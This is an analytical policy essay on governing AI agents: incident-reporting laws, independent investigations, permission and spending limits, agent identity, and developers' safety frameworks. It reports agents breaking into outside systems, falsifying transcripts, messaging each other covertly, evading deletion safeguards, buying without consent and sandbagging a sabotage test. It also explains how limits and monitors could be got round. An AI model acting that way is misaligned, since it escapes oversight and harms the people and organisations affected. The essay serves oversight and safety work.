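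California's government has taken the narrow view. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of tampering.

The EU code sets a simpler test, because a serious cyberattack is reportable without proof of deception or mass casualties. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's duty begins only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and was on sale by late August. If it was already on the market in July, the incident could have been reportable, since the code also covers indirect involvement. A duty that depends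 on whether a model is on the market is badly suited to incidents inside laboratories, where the most capable models are first used.

### When the clock starts

Every deadline in the table starts when the developer learns of the incident. If all four regimes had applied to the Hugging Face incident, and the deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the New York and Illinois reports would have been due on 23 July, the EU report on 25 July and the Californian report on 4 August. Hugging Face had cut off the agents at least ten days before the first of these dates. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, two days before the first report to officials would have been due.

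An earlier trigger would have been more useful than a shorter deadline. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the agents reached Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after they reached it. Nobody could have named the target on 30 June, but an official who received a report that day might have asked why the tests were still running.

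None of the four texts requires a report of a near miss on its own. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and it calls for information on patterns of near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

A reporting deadline that depends on when a company learns of an incident also gives careless companies more time. New York and Illinois partly address this by counting from when a developer has facts that justify a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it cannot gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. But a company that never looks at its alerts may not have those facts.

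### Voluntary disclosure

OpenAI published its account of the incident although it had no clear legal duty to, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days. OpenAI set up its own disclosure system in September, and Anthropic published a report in October. The public has learned far more from these accounts than it would have from a short statement to a state office.

The weakness of companies' own incident reports is that the company decides what to leave out. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that other developers might have had failures they had not disclosed. Meta soon disclosed a failure of its own. Forlini notes that OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face incident omitted the prompt it had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the instructions encouraged the agents' behavior.

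In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI has since filed an EU report about a German wiki, apparently the same site. According to The Next Web, outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitors or any regulator, discovered that incident.

Arnold and Llerena add that a voluntary system rewards companies for staying silent, because those that volunteer information attract more scrutiny. This may help explain OpenAI's request, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that already discloses its incidents gives up little by supporting a disclosure requirement that would also apply to its competitors.

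### Whistleblowers

If a company doesn't report an incident, its employees may be the only other people who know about it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns with the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a disclosure accuses. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

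Illinois has similar protections but not that rule on proof. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on other laws.

California's protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer probably qualifies, but a researcher who happened to notice the agents' messages in May might not. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the Hugging Face incident was not reportable, the developer broke no reporting duty by keeping quiet about it, and the employee would have had to point to a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The act also does not protect an employee who warns the company under attack,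 which may be the quickest way to prevent harm. California's general whistleblower law still applies to everyone else, but it mainly protects people who report violations of the law.

### Counting incidents from outside

Researchers can also collect incidents without waiting for a company or its staff to report them. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rely largely on news reports, which rarely cover incidents such as a coding agent quietly ignoring an instruction. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) criticises such databases for favouring newsworthy stories and for sometimes taking weeks or months to add an entry.

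The Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted on the social network X. It searches for posts that mention both AI and scheming, and keeps only those with a screenshot of the conversation or a link to it. After a preliminary screening, posts receive a score out of nine for the strength of the evidence. Those that score five or more count as incidents, and the researchers remove duplicates.

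The Observatory identified 698 incidents from 183,420 transcripts between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The Centre later counted about 340 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, nearly three times the earlier monthly average of 116. None of the 698 was catastrophic. The Observatory also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, such as a single action against a user's wishes, so many were not scheming in the full sense.

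These posts are good evidence that a behaviour occurs outside laboratories. Some describe agents that got round safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that such behaviour happens only in contrived experiments.

The reported incidents are much weaker evidence of how often agents misbehave. The Observatory does not know how many tasks agents carried out in the same months. If people gave agents five times as much work and the agents misbehaved at the same rate, incidents would rise fivefold with no change in the models. Posts about scheming grew more slowly than incidents, which suggests that public interest alone does not explain the increase, but this comparison does not measure how much people used agents.

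The people who post are also not typical, because users of X include many AI professionals, who may be quicker to recognise odd behaviour and readier to share it. Nobody posts about deception that users didn't notice, or about agents inside a company's private tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that shared links cannot be faked, but screenshots can. Because so few transcripts contain an incident, even rare scoring errors matter. If the scoring wrongly accepted one harmless transcript in a thousand, it would create about 180 false incidents, a quarter of the total.

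*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about what else outsiders could monitor. The specialists favoured looking for agents that do far more than a task requires, or that use highly sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. Another promising source is traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. The paper nevertheless concludes that public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the best evidence is in companies' private logs. It recommends an international monitor that is independent of developers, including financially. Shaffer Shane advised on the study, so it is not a fully independent endorsement of the Observatory.

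### Independent investigation

Reports and counts seldom explain why an agent misbehaved. After the Hugging Face incident, the research organisation METR proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. METR already had a good idea of how common such incidents were, because in May it had used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions.

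The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what these investigations would cover. Investigators would first establish which models took part and under what safeguards, how the models' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with it.

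Investigators would need enough access to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also test versions of the model trained without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

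OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research part of this. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke to staff. But Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. It also reports that OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, whereas Forlini gives 7 to 13 July, when the transcripts are concentrated. Either way, the review left out May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed the behaviour. The investigators could explain in detail what the agents did, but not why OpenAI let the tests continue.

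After the Hugging Face incident, the company under investigation chose the investigators, the dates and the questions. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, is separate from the agency that regulates airlines. It decides for itself what to examine, can demand evidence and publishes its findings. It cannot fine anyone or order changes, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank.

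Investigators of AI incidents could run the same model again hundreds of times, an advantage over air crash investigators, who cannot repeat a crash. Finding the cause may still be harder, because tracing an agent's behaviour back to its training is a much younger science than explaining why metal breaks. An airliner crash is also hard to conceal, whereas a break-in by an agent can go unnoticed for weeks. An AI accident board would therefore need a strong reporting duty to learn of the incidents it should investigate.

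### Objections to wider reporting

Developers reasonably worry that reports will expose trade secrets or flaws that attackers could use, but the laws largely address this. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the officials who publish annual summaries must leave out names and sensitive details. California's first summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

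More seriously, this secrecy makes reports less useful as warnings. The reporting clauses of the state laws do not require anyone to tell a company when an agent has attacked it. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose leaks of personal data. The law could require a developer to alert the victim at once and send the technical details to the government in confidence. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn other companies with the same weakness.

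Some also fear that a wider duty would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The number of reports depends on which incidents the law covers. Four large developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, or seven or eight a month. If each case took an official a week to examine, two officials could keep up with that number, but the Observatory's 340 cases a month would need about 80 officials.

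A sensible rule would require prompt notice of a short list of events that staff can recognise without judging whether an agent is being deceptive, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside system. The agents' first unauthorised contact with the internet in May might have required such a notice. Developers could put lesser events into a periodic summary, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and anonymise some of them. A company dealing with an emergency could report only that an event had occurred and explain it later.

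The most serious objection is that the officials who receive the reports may be able to do little with them. SB 53 directs California's Office of Emergency Services to review reports and allows it to pass them on, but the law's reporting section gives the office no power to demand records or inspect a laboratory. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and members of Congress have asked OpenAI for documents, with little success. New York's office will be better able to act on reports, because it can make rules and charge large developers for its running costs. It can also share with other agencies companies' assessments of the risks from their internal models. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention only incident reports and, in California, whistleblower reports.

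A weak regulator cannot tell whether companies obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of incident reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that nobody has reported it. Whenever an incident becomes public, California could ask the developer to explain in writing why it was or was not reportable, and check the answer against the company's records, which it would need the power to inspect.

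## Limiting what agents may do and knowing whose they are

Reports and investigations deal with what an agent has already done. A company can also decide beforehand what its agents will be able to do, without knowing what goals they picked up in training. This is the main appeal of the framework in the playbook by Stix and colleagues, which considers an agent's deployment context, affordances and permissions, in that order.

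### Starting outside the model

A more direct approach would be to measure a model's dangerous abilities and tendencies, and restrict any model that had too many of them. Stix and colleagues agree that this would be ideal but think the science is not ready. Researchers have not settled which capabilities matter. Even when they agree on one, such as the ability to spread and survive independently, they may disagree about what it includes, for instance whether the system would have to copy itself. Nobody has established how much of any capability is too much, or how to add up several moderate ones.

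A company knows much more about an agent's surroundings than about what the agent would try to do. A finance manager can find out in minutes whether an agent's account can pay out $50,000, but no test can yet show reliably whether the agent would ever try to do so. A limit on what the account can pay out also helps against careless instructions, hijacking and ordinary software faults, so nobody has to diagnose the cause first.

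An agent's deployment context is what it is for and where it works. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army has a different context from one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could spread because the surroundings are too complex or leave too little time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research itself. In any context, the company should work out how a failure might pass through connected systems, including those that do not use AI. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

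The company then reviews the agent's affordances. It asks whether the task requires each tool and lists everything the tool makes possible, including unintended uses. For example, a tool for creating cloud accounts might let an agent assign itself more computing power. Finally, the company limits the remaining tools to the permissions the task needs, and weighs the time each permission saves against the oversight it removes. It repeats the whole process at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

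### A purchasing agent at a water utility

Suppose a water utility wants an agent to buy supplies. Drinking water is critical infrastructure, but ordering spare parts is a fairly ordinary use, much like transcribing documents for an army. Purchases that affect the water are the exception. If the agent orders the wrong treatment chemical, the mistake could affect customers even though the agent doesn't operate any pumps.

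The agent needs to see stock levels, read approved suppliers' catalogues and place orders. It does not need a general web browser, an email account or any connection to the machinery. A sensible set of rules might look like this:

| Action | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels and approved catalogues | Allowed | A read-only account |
| Order listed spare parts for up to $500 | Allowed, up to 20 payments an hour | The payment system refuses anything larger or faster, and any other supplier |
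| Order treatment chemicals, or spend more than $500 | A named buyer approves | The order waits until the buyer releases it from a separate account |
| Add a supplier, change bank details or raise its own limits | Barred | The agent's account has no such function |
| Operate pumps or chemical dosing | Barred | No connection to the control network |

A limit of $500 per payment is easy to get round, even by accident. An agent that needed a $5,000 pump could buy it as ten separate parts, which would take half an hour at 20 payments an hour. The utility therefore also needs to know how much the agent could spend in total before anyone noticed:

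exposure = largest payment × payments per hour × hours unnoticed

If a faulty agent runs for six hours, the exposure is $500 × 20 × 6 = $60,000. Stopping it within 30 minutes limits the exposure to $500 × 20 × 0.5 = $5,000.

Faster detection could therefore save $55,000, but the utility can get nearly the same result by limiting how often the agent can make payments. If the agent usually makes a dozen payments a day, it doesn't need to make 20 an hour. A limit of two an hour reduces the exposure after six hours to $6,000, and the utility doesn't have to buy a monitor or staff a night shift.

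Thirty minutes may also be optimistic. The security executive writing in TechRadar describes incidents in which detection, notification or confirmation took between 72 days and about four months. At 20 payments an hour, day and night, 72 days comes to more than $17 million. The utility's accountants would presumably notice before then, but a daily budget is more reliable. With a budget of $3,000, a runaway agent would run out of money in 18 minutes and have to stop until the next day. Losses could still reach $216,000 over 72 days, so the utility would need to detect the problem even with a budget in place.

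The calculation counts only money paid out. A $500 order for the wrong seal could disable a pump and cost far more than $500. Ten agents with the same limits could also spend ten times as much. The period counted ends when the payments stop, rather than when somebody sees an alert.

### Whether the limits hold

All these figures assume that the agent cannot exceed its limits. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, but it bought the item. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. The training may have made unapproved purchases less likely, but it did not make them impossible.

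Removing the agent's own access may not be enough either. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that even an agent with tightly restricted access may widen it by exploiting a flaw or finding forgotten credentials. People often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. The agents inside OpenAI's network could read hundreds of stored secrets. The utility should therefore search for stray credentials before it lets an agent onto its network.

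Sometimes the gap is in another organisation's system. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* mentions an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. Few people would think to test a gym's software before asking an agent to book a class, so the gym has to fix the weakness.

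The most direct check is to log in with the agent's credentials and attempt everything the rules forbid. The Singaporean test kit, launched in October 2026, similarly examines which unauthorised actions an agent could take, as well as whether it kept to its permissions. Such tests can miss routes that no tester thinks of, which is a reason to keep the budget even when the other limits seem sound.

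### Human approval

Approval protects the utility only if the buyer reads the orders. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them without thinking. Attackers already exploit this by sending someone login prompts until the person accepts one. NIST's warning rests on that analogy, not on experiments with agents, but it is plausible. A buyer who had to approve 20 orders an hour would have three minutes for each and no time for other work. If only chemicals and large orders needed approval, there might be four a day, and the buyer could ring the supplier about any that looked odd.

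Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends this kind of selectivity in its framework for agents. It asks organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works. IMDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If a buyer has approved the last 2,000 orders, the agent may be excellent, or the buyer may have stopped reading them. The utility can check by occasionally adding an order that a careful buyer would reject.

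A person can also reduce the number of requests by approving a whole plan of action at the start, which NIST calls a "flight plan". This works only if the software stops the agent when it departs from the plan. NIST also points out that an agent that can ask its user for more information may ask for a password. The approval screen should never let the buyer give it one. It would also be wise to give someone other than the buyer the power to widen the agent's permissions, because Stix and colleagues expect that advanced agents may become able to persuade poorly informed people to grant them more.

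### Identifiers and records

If an employee lends an agent a password, the utility's records will list the agent's orders under the employee's name, whether or not the employee knew about them. NIST therefore argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and access rights, linked to the user or system that operates them.

It is less clear what an identifier should attach to. In the NIST discussion draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether it should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organisation. Identifying the model would not be enough, because thousands of companies may use the same one. An identifier for each running agent would be most useful to the utility, with a record of the model version, the employee who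 started the agent and the permissions it received.

A company can issue identifiers for the agents it uses internally. Standards for this already exist, including SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity, and OAuth, which issues digital passes that specify what the holder may access. Between organisations, there is no obvious issuer. A developer can vouch for its model but may not know who is using it, while a government can vouch for a company but would struggle to register millions of agents that each exist for a few minutes. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is looking at credentials that would link a consumer's agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. The question also came up in Singapore's parliament in November 2026, during a debate on a national digital identity infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers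 for AI agents?* (2026), the minister, Jasmin Lau, said the government was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners.

Identifiers make it easier to trace an action. If a supplier receives a strange order, it can tell the utility which agent sent it, and the utility can find out who started that agent and with what permissions. The same records may help a court decide who should pay for the damage, provided the agent could not edit them. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted organisations to keep records of their models, data sources and outside suppliers. If a developer withdrew a faulty model, the utility would then know which of its agents to stop.

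Identifiers also let the utility stop one faulty agent without stopping the rest, provided each agent has its own credentials. If five agents share a key, cancelling it halts all five, and someone may hesitate to disrupt the other four. Short-lived credentials help mainly against theft. If a credential expires after 15 minutes, a thief can make at most five payments with it, worth $2,500. But the agent itself may keep receiving new credentials until someone blocks the renewals. Any agents to which it has delegated work also need to lose their access, or they may carry on after it has stopped.

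These measures do not work well against an agent whose operator does not cooperate. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, but identifiers might not have helped identify their operator, since an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials appears under somebody else's name.

Open-weight models create a similar difficulty, because anyone who adapts one could remove any identifier the developer added. The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies* quotes Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, telling parliament that many people can adapt such models for bad purposes. A rule that every agent must carry an identifier would therefore be unenforceable if the identifier were built into the model. It is more practical for banks, cloud providers and suppliers to require an identified account before accepting an agent's requests, whichever model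 it uses.

But an agent without an identifier can still pretend to be a person. NIST acknowledges that businesses may struggle to tell the difference, especially when customers share their passwords with their agents. A business could make all its customers prove they are human, but this would burden everyone to catch a few agents.

### The standards so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence runs the project. Its February draft covered agents inside companies but not those from untrusted sources, which are the harder problem. The draft drew around 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, and the centre has since decided to cover consumers' agents too.

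In October NIST published ten design principles for AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record it cannot alter. NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but companies deploying agents today lack complete instructions for applying the principles.

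Singapore has concentrated more on limits and responsibilities. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, presents the framework as guidance for organisations. Conventus Law, a legal news service, says the framework advises organisations to define each agent's permissions and to make agents follow fixed procedures instead of choosing every step themselves. In October, after the summer's incidents, the government said it was reviewing its rules. The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reports that the minister Josephine Teo wants limits to depend on the sensitivity of the data and systems, the agent's autonomy, how severe the harm could be and how easily it could be repaired. These criteria would suit the utility's rules, because the utility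 can return an unwanted box of bolts to the supplier, whereas contaminated water may make people ill before anyone can correct the mistake.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Permissions usually cover one action at a time, but a series of permitted actions can still do harm. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta's Muse agent, which shared an online seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge. Giving an address and arranging a collection are both normal parts of a sale.

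*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes that governments limit how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. Developers would first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself. If there is good evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry a very low risk, agents could take *T* actions in a row, on the assumption that one more adds little risk. If experience shows that sequences of *T* actions are also very low-risk, the limit could rise to *T* + 1. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, not internal reasoning.

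Companies would tell a regulator which actions an agent could take, how many it could take alone and what evidence showed that shorter sequences were safe. The regulator would decide whether to allow the agent, and could set different limits for different types of agent. For the purchasing agent, a limit of ten payments between human checks would cap unchecked spending at $5,000. That equals the exposure when someone notices a fault within 30 minutes, but the limit does not depend on anyone noticing.

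Most existing thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that much of agents' ability now comes from computation they do while working, which these thresholds do not include. Counting that computation too would be difficult because there is no clear line between training and use. Agents can store results and reuse them later, many copies can work on one problem in parallel, and some agents may keep learning.

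Rules based on what an agent is for have a different weakness. A rule for water utilities would treat a purchasing agent that stops after every order the same as one that runs unattended all weekend. Osogami's limit would distinguish between them. But a simple count would treat ten orders for paper the same as ten orders for chlorine, so the regulator would still need to consider what the agent is for. Osogami accepts that the limit should be only one part of a wider set of rules.

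The proposal has serious practical problems. If an agent can choose among ten actions, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five actions and 10 billion sequences of ten. Nobody could test them all, and a sample could easily miss a rare dangerous one. It is also unclear what counts as one action. Running a program might count as one, even if the program then places a thousand orders. Companies would propose their own definitions and would have a reason to choose broad ones.

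Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. Having the payment system count them would be safer, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their transcripts. An agent that reaches its limit could also hand the work to another agent whose count starts at zero. To prevent this, Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. This gap may matter in practice, because OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another without being told to.

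### Usefulness, privacy and cost

Companies may object that an agent with so many restrictions is hardly worth having. Stix and colleagues concede that their framework makes agents less useful, and expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen the limits over time. The utility can reduce this pressure by freely allowing actions that are cheap and easy to reverse. After a few months, its records will show which permissions the agent never used and which approvals wasted time. The utility should be slower to remove the budget or the bar on chemical dosing, because months of good behaviour on small orders are weak evidence of what the agent would do with greater powers.

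The privacy objection is stronger for consumers than for companies. Booth and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of users' prompts and of the data an agent receives, which could reveal a great deal about a person's health, finances or opinions. A permanent identifier would also let businesses share records of what someone's agent had bought. One remedy is for the shop to see only a number, while the issuer keeps the name and discloses it under a court order. A new number for each task would protect people better, but then a shop could not recognise an agent that had caused trouble the day before. Deleting records early would also protect privacy, but if an incident can take four months to confirm, records kept for 30 days will be gone by then.

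Suppose that checking every order costs $15 an hour in staff time, or $30,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours, and cuts the loss a runaway agent causes from $60,000 to $5,000. The checks then pay for themselves only if such incidents happen at least once every 22 months. A lower payment rate and a daily budget cost almost nothing, so a small company should start with those.

Identity systems cost more to set up, and they don't cover agents that nobody registers. Tan told parliament that employees may start using AI tools on their own initiative. NIST says the secure option for consumers also has to be the easy one, and the same is probably true at work. Many employees will share a password with an agent if that takes one minute and getting an approved agent takes two weeks.

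## Developers' risk thresholds, outside audits and pauses

Before a deployer can limit an agent, the developer decides whether to train a more capable model, let its own staff use it or sell it. Most leading developers have published rules for these decisions, known as safety frameworks. The idea dates from 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

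### How a framework works

A developer's risk framework has four parts. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, and the company uses a test to estimate whether the model has it. If it does, the company must put a safeguard in place before going further. A decision-maker then judges whether the safeguard is good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two risk thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "high" level, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "critical" level, OpenAI has pledged to pause development.

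The test for whether a model has reached a risk threshold is often the weak part of a policy, because its result is open to argument. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), several experts said that the break-in at Hugging Face appeared to show that OpenAI's models had reached the critical level. In cybersecurity, that level means roughly that a model can exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Nobody had given the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face, which supports the experts' view. But one break-in does not show that the agents could do the same to many well-defended systems, so OpenAI could reasonably dispute the experts' conclusion.

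Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a different model. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger, because a company that had to prove the danger first could keep going while the evidence was unclear. But the trigger did not determine what OpenAI would do next. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, and OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring and containment. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at least three weeks after the first announcement.

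### Loss of control in the three main frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that sabotage is plausible. The sabotage must be severe enough to irreversibly and substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that every developer with such a system make a strong argument that this will not happen. Anthropic itself commits only to reporting on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to follow the recommendation but does not guarantee it.

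Anthropic used to promise more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations:

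- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Several companies will probably be close together, with at least one of them careless or secretive. Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but it has not promised to do so in this situation.

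Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels". It extended its safety reviews in September 2025 to models that might resist shutdown or control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines misalignment with the risks of automating AI research. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but calls its new governance section thin, and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

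OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mentions human control mainly as something that AI self-improvement could make harder. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, gives loss of control its own risk tier.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where loss of control appears | AI self-improvement, and a separate tier in the Frontier Governance Framework | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Combined with automated AI research |
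| What the company has to show | Sufficient safeguards before deployment | A strong argument against catastrophic sabotage, though it does not guarantee one | An argument that severe risks are acceptably low |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Emergency trigger | A procedure for critical safety incidents, in the Frontier Governance Framework | None | None in the approval process |

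These thresholds mostly concern what a model can do or how heavily people rely on it, and an agent's behaviour would not trigger them. OpenAI's on-call staff could not have used a threshold for hacking ability to decide whether to stop the test on 27 June. OpenAI's incident procedure comes closest to filling this gap. Anthropic has a process for staff to report breaches of its policy, but the policy names no event that would require anyone to stop a running model. A framework could easily list such events, for example an agent disabling a monitor, and specify who must act when one happens.

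### Agents inside the company

Early safety frameworks mainly covered the release of models, but a check before release would not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic expects its sabotage threshold to matter first inside AI companies. A model that writes code and runs experiments there could influence its successor's training and tamper with the evidence the developer uses to judge that successor's safety. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

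Anthropic also covers some internal models in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This helps hold the company to account but is far too slow to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), goes further than the policy and wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

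Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to apply a definition to a real company. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, a normal year brings a 9-fold improvement. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

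WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason. METR measured only one kind of task, whereas Anthropic's definition of the threshold concerns abilities overall. METR also compared the pace with the previous year's, while Anthropic compares it with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. It is defensible to read the estimate as showing that the threshold has been crossed, or as not showing this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the company's risk assessments, and deciding that a model had crossed the threshold would place their own company under stricter duties.

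### Safety cases

When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares safeguards and then writes a safety case. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* defines this as an assessable argument that severe risks are acceptably low. A governance body must approve the safety case before general release. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, but an AI model, unlike a reactor, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

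A developer might want an agent to write some of the training code for its next model. The developer's safety case could argue that the agent is unable to sabotage the work unnoticed, that the constraints on the agent would prevent it from doing so, or that the agent has no harmful aim.

To argue that an agent is incapable of sabotage, a developer could tell it to hide flaws in code and check whether reviewers find them all. This is the easiest argument to make for a weak model, and Anthropic expects early safety cases to rely on it. It becomes less convincing as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold it used at the time, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. The argument also assumes that the model tries its best in the test. A model that quietly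 underperformed in a sabotage test, as GPT-6 Astra did in some safety research, would appear too incompetent to be dangerous.

The case for constraint is that the agent could not do serious harm even if it tried, because people review its code, another system monitors it, and it cannot access the model weights or the logs. Like a limit on permissions, constraint works whatever the agent's goals are, but only if the barriers hold. OpenAI's barriers failed in May.

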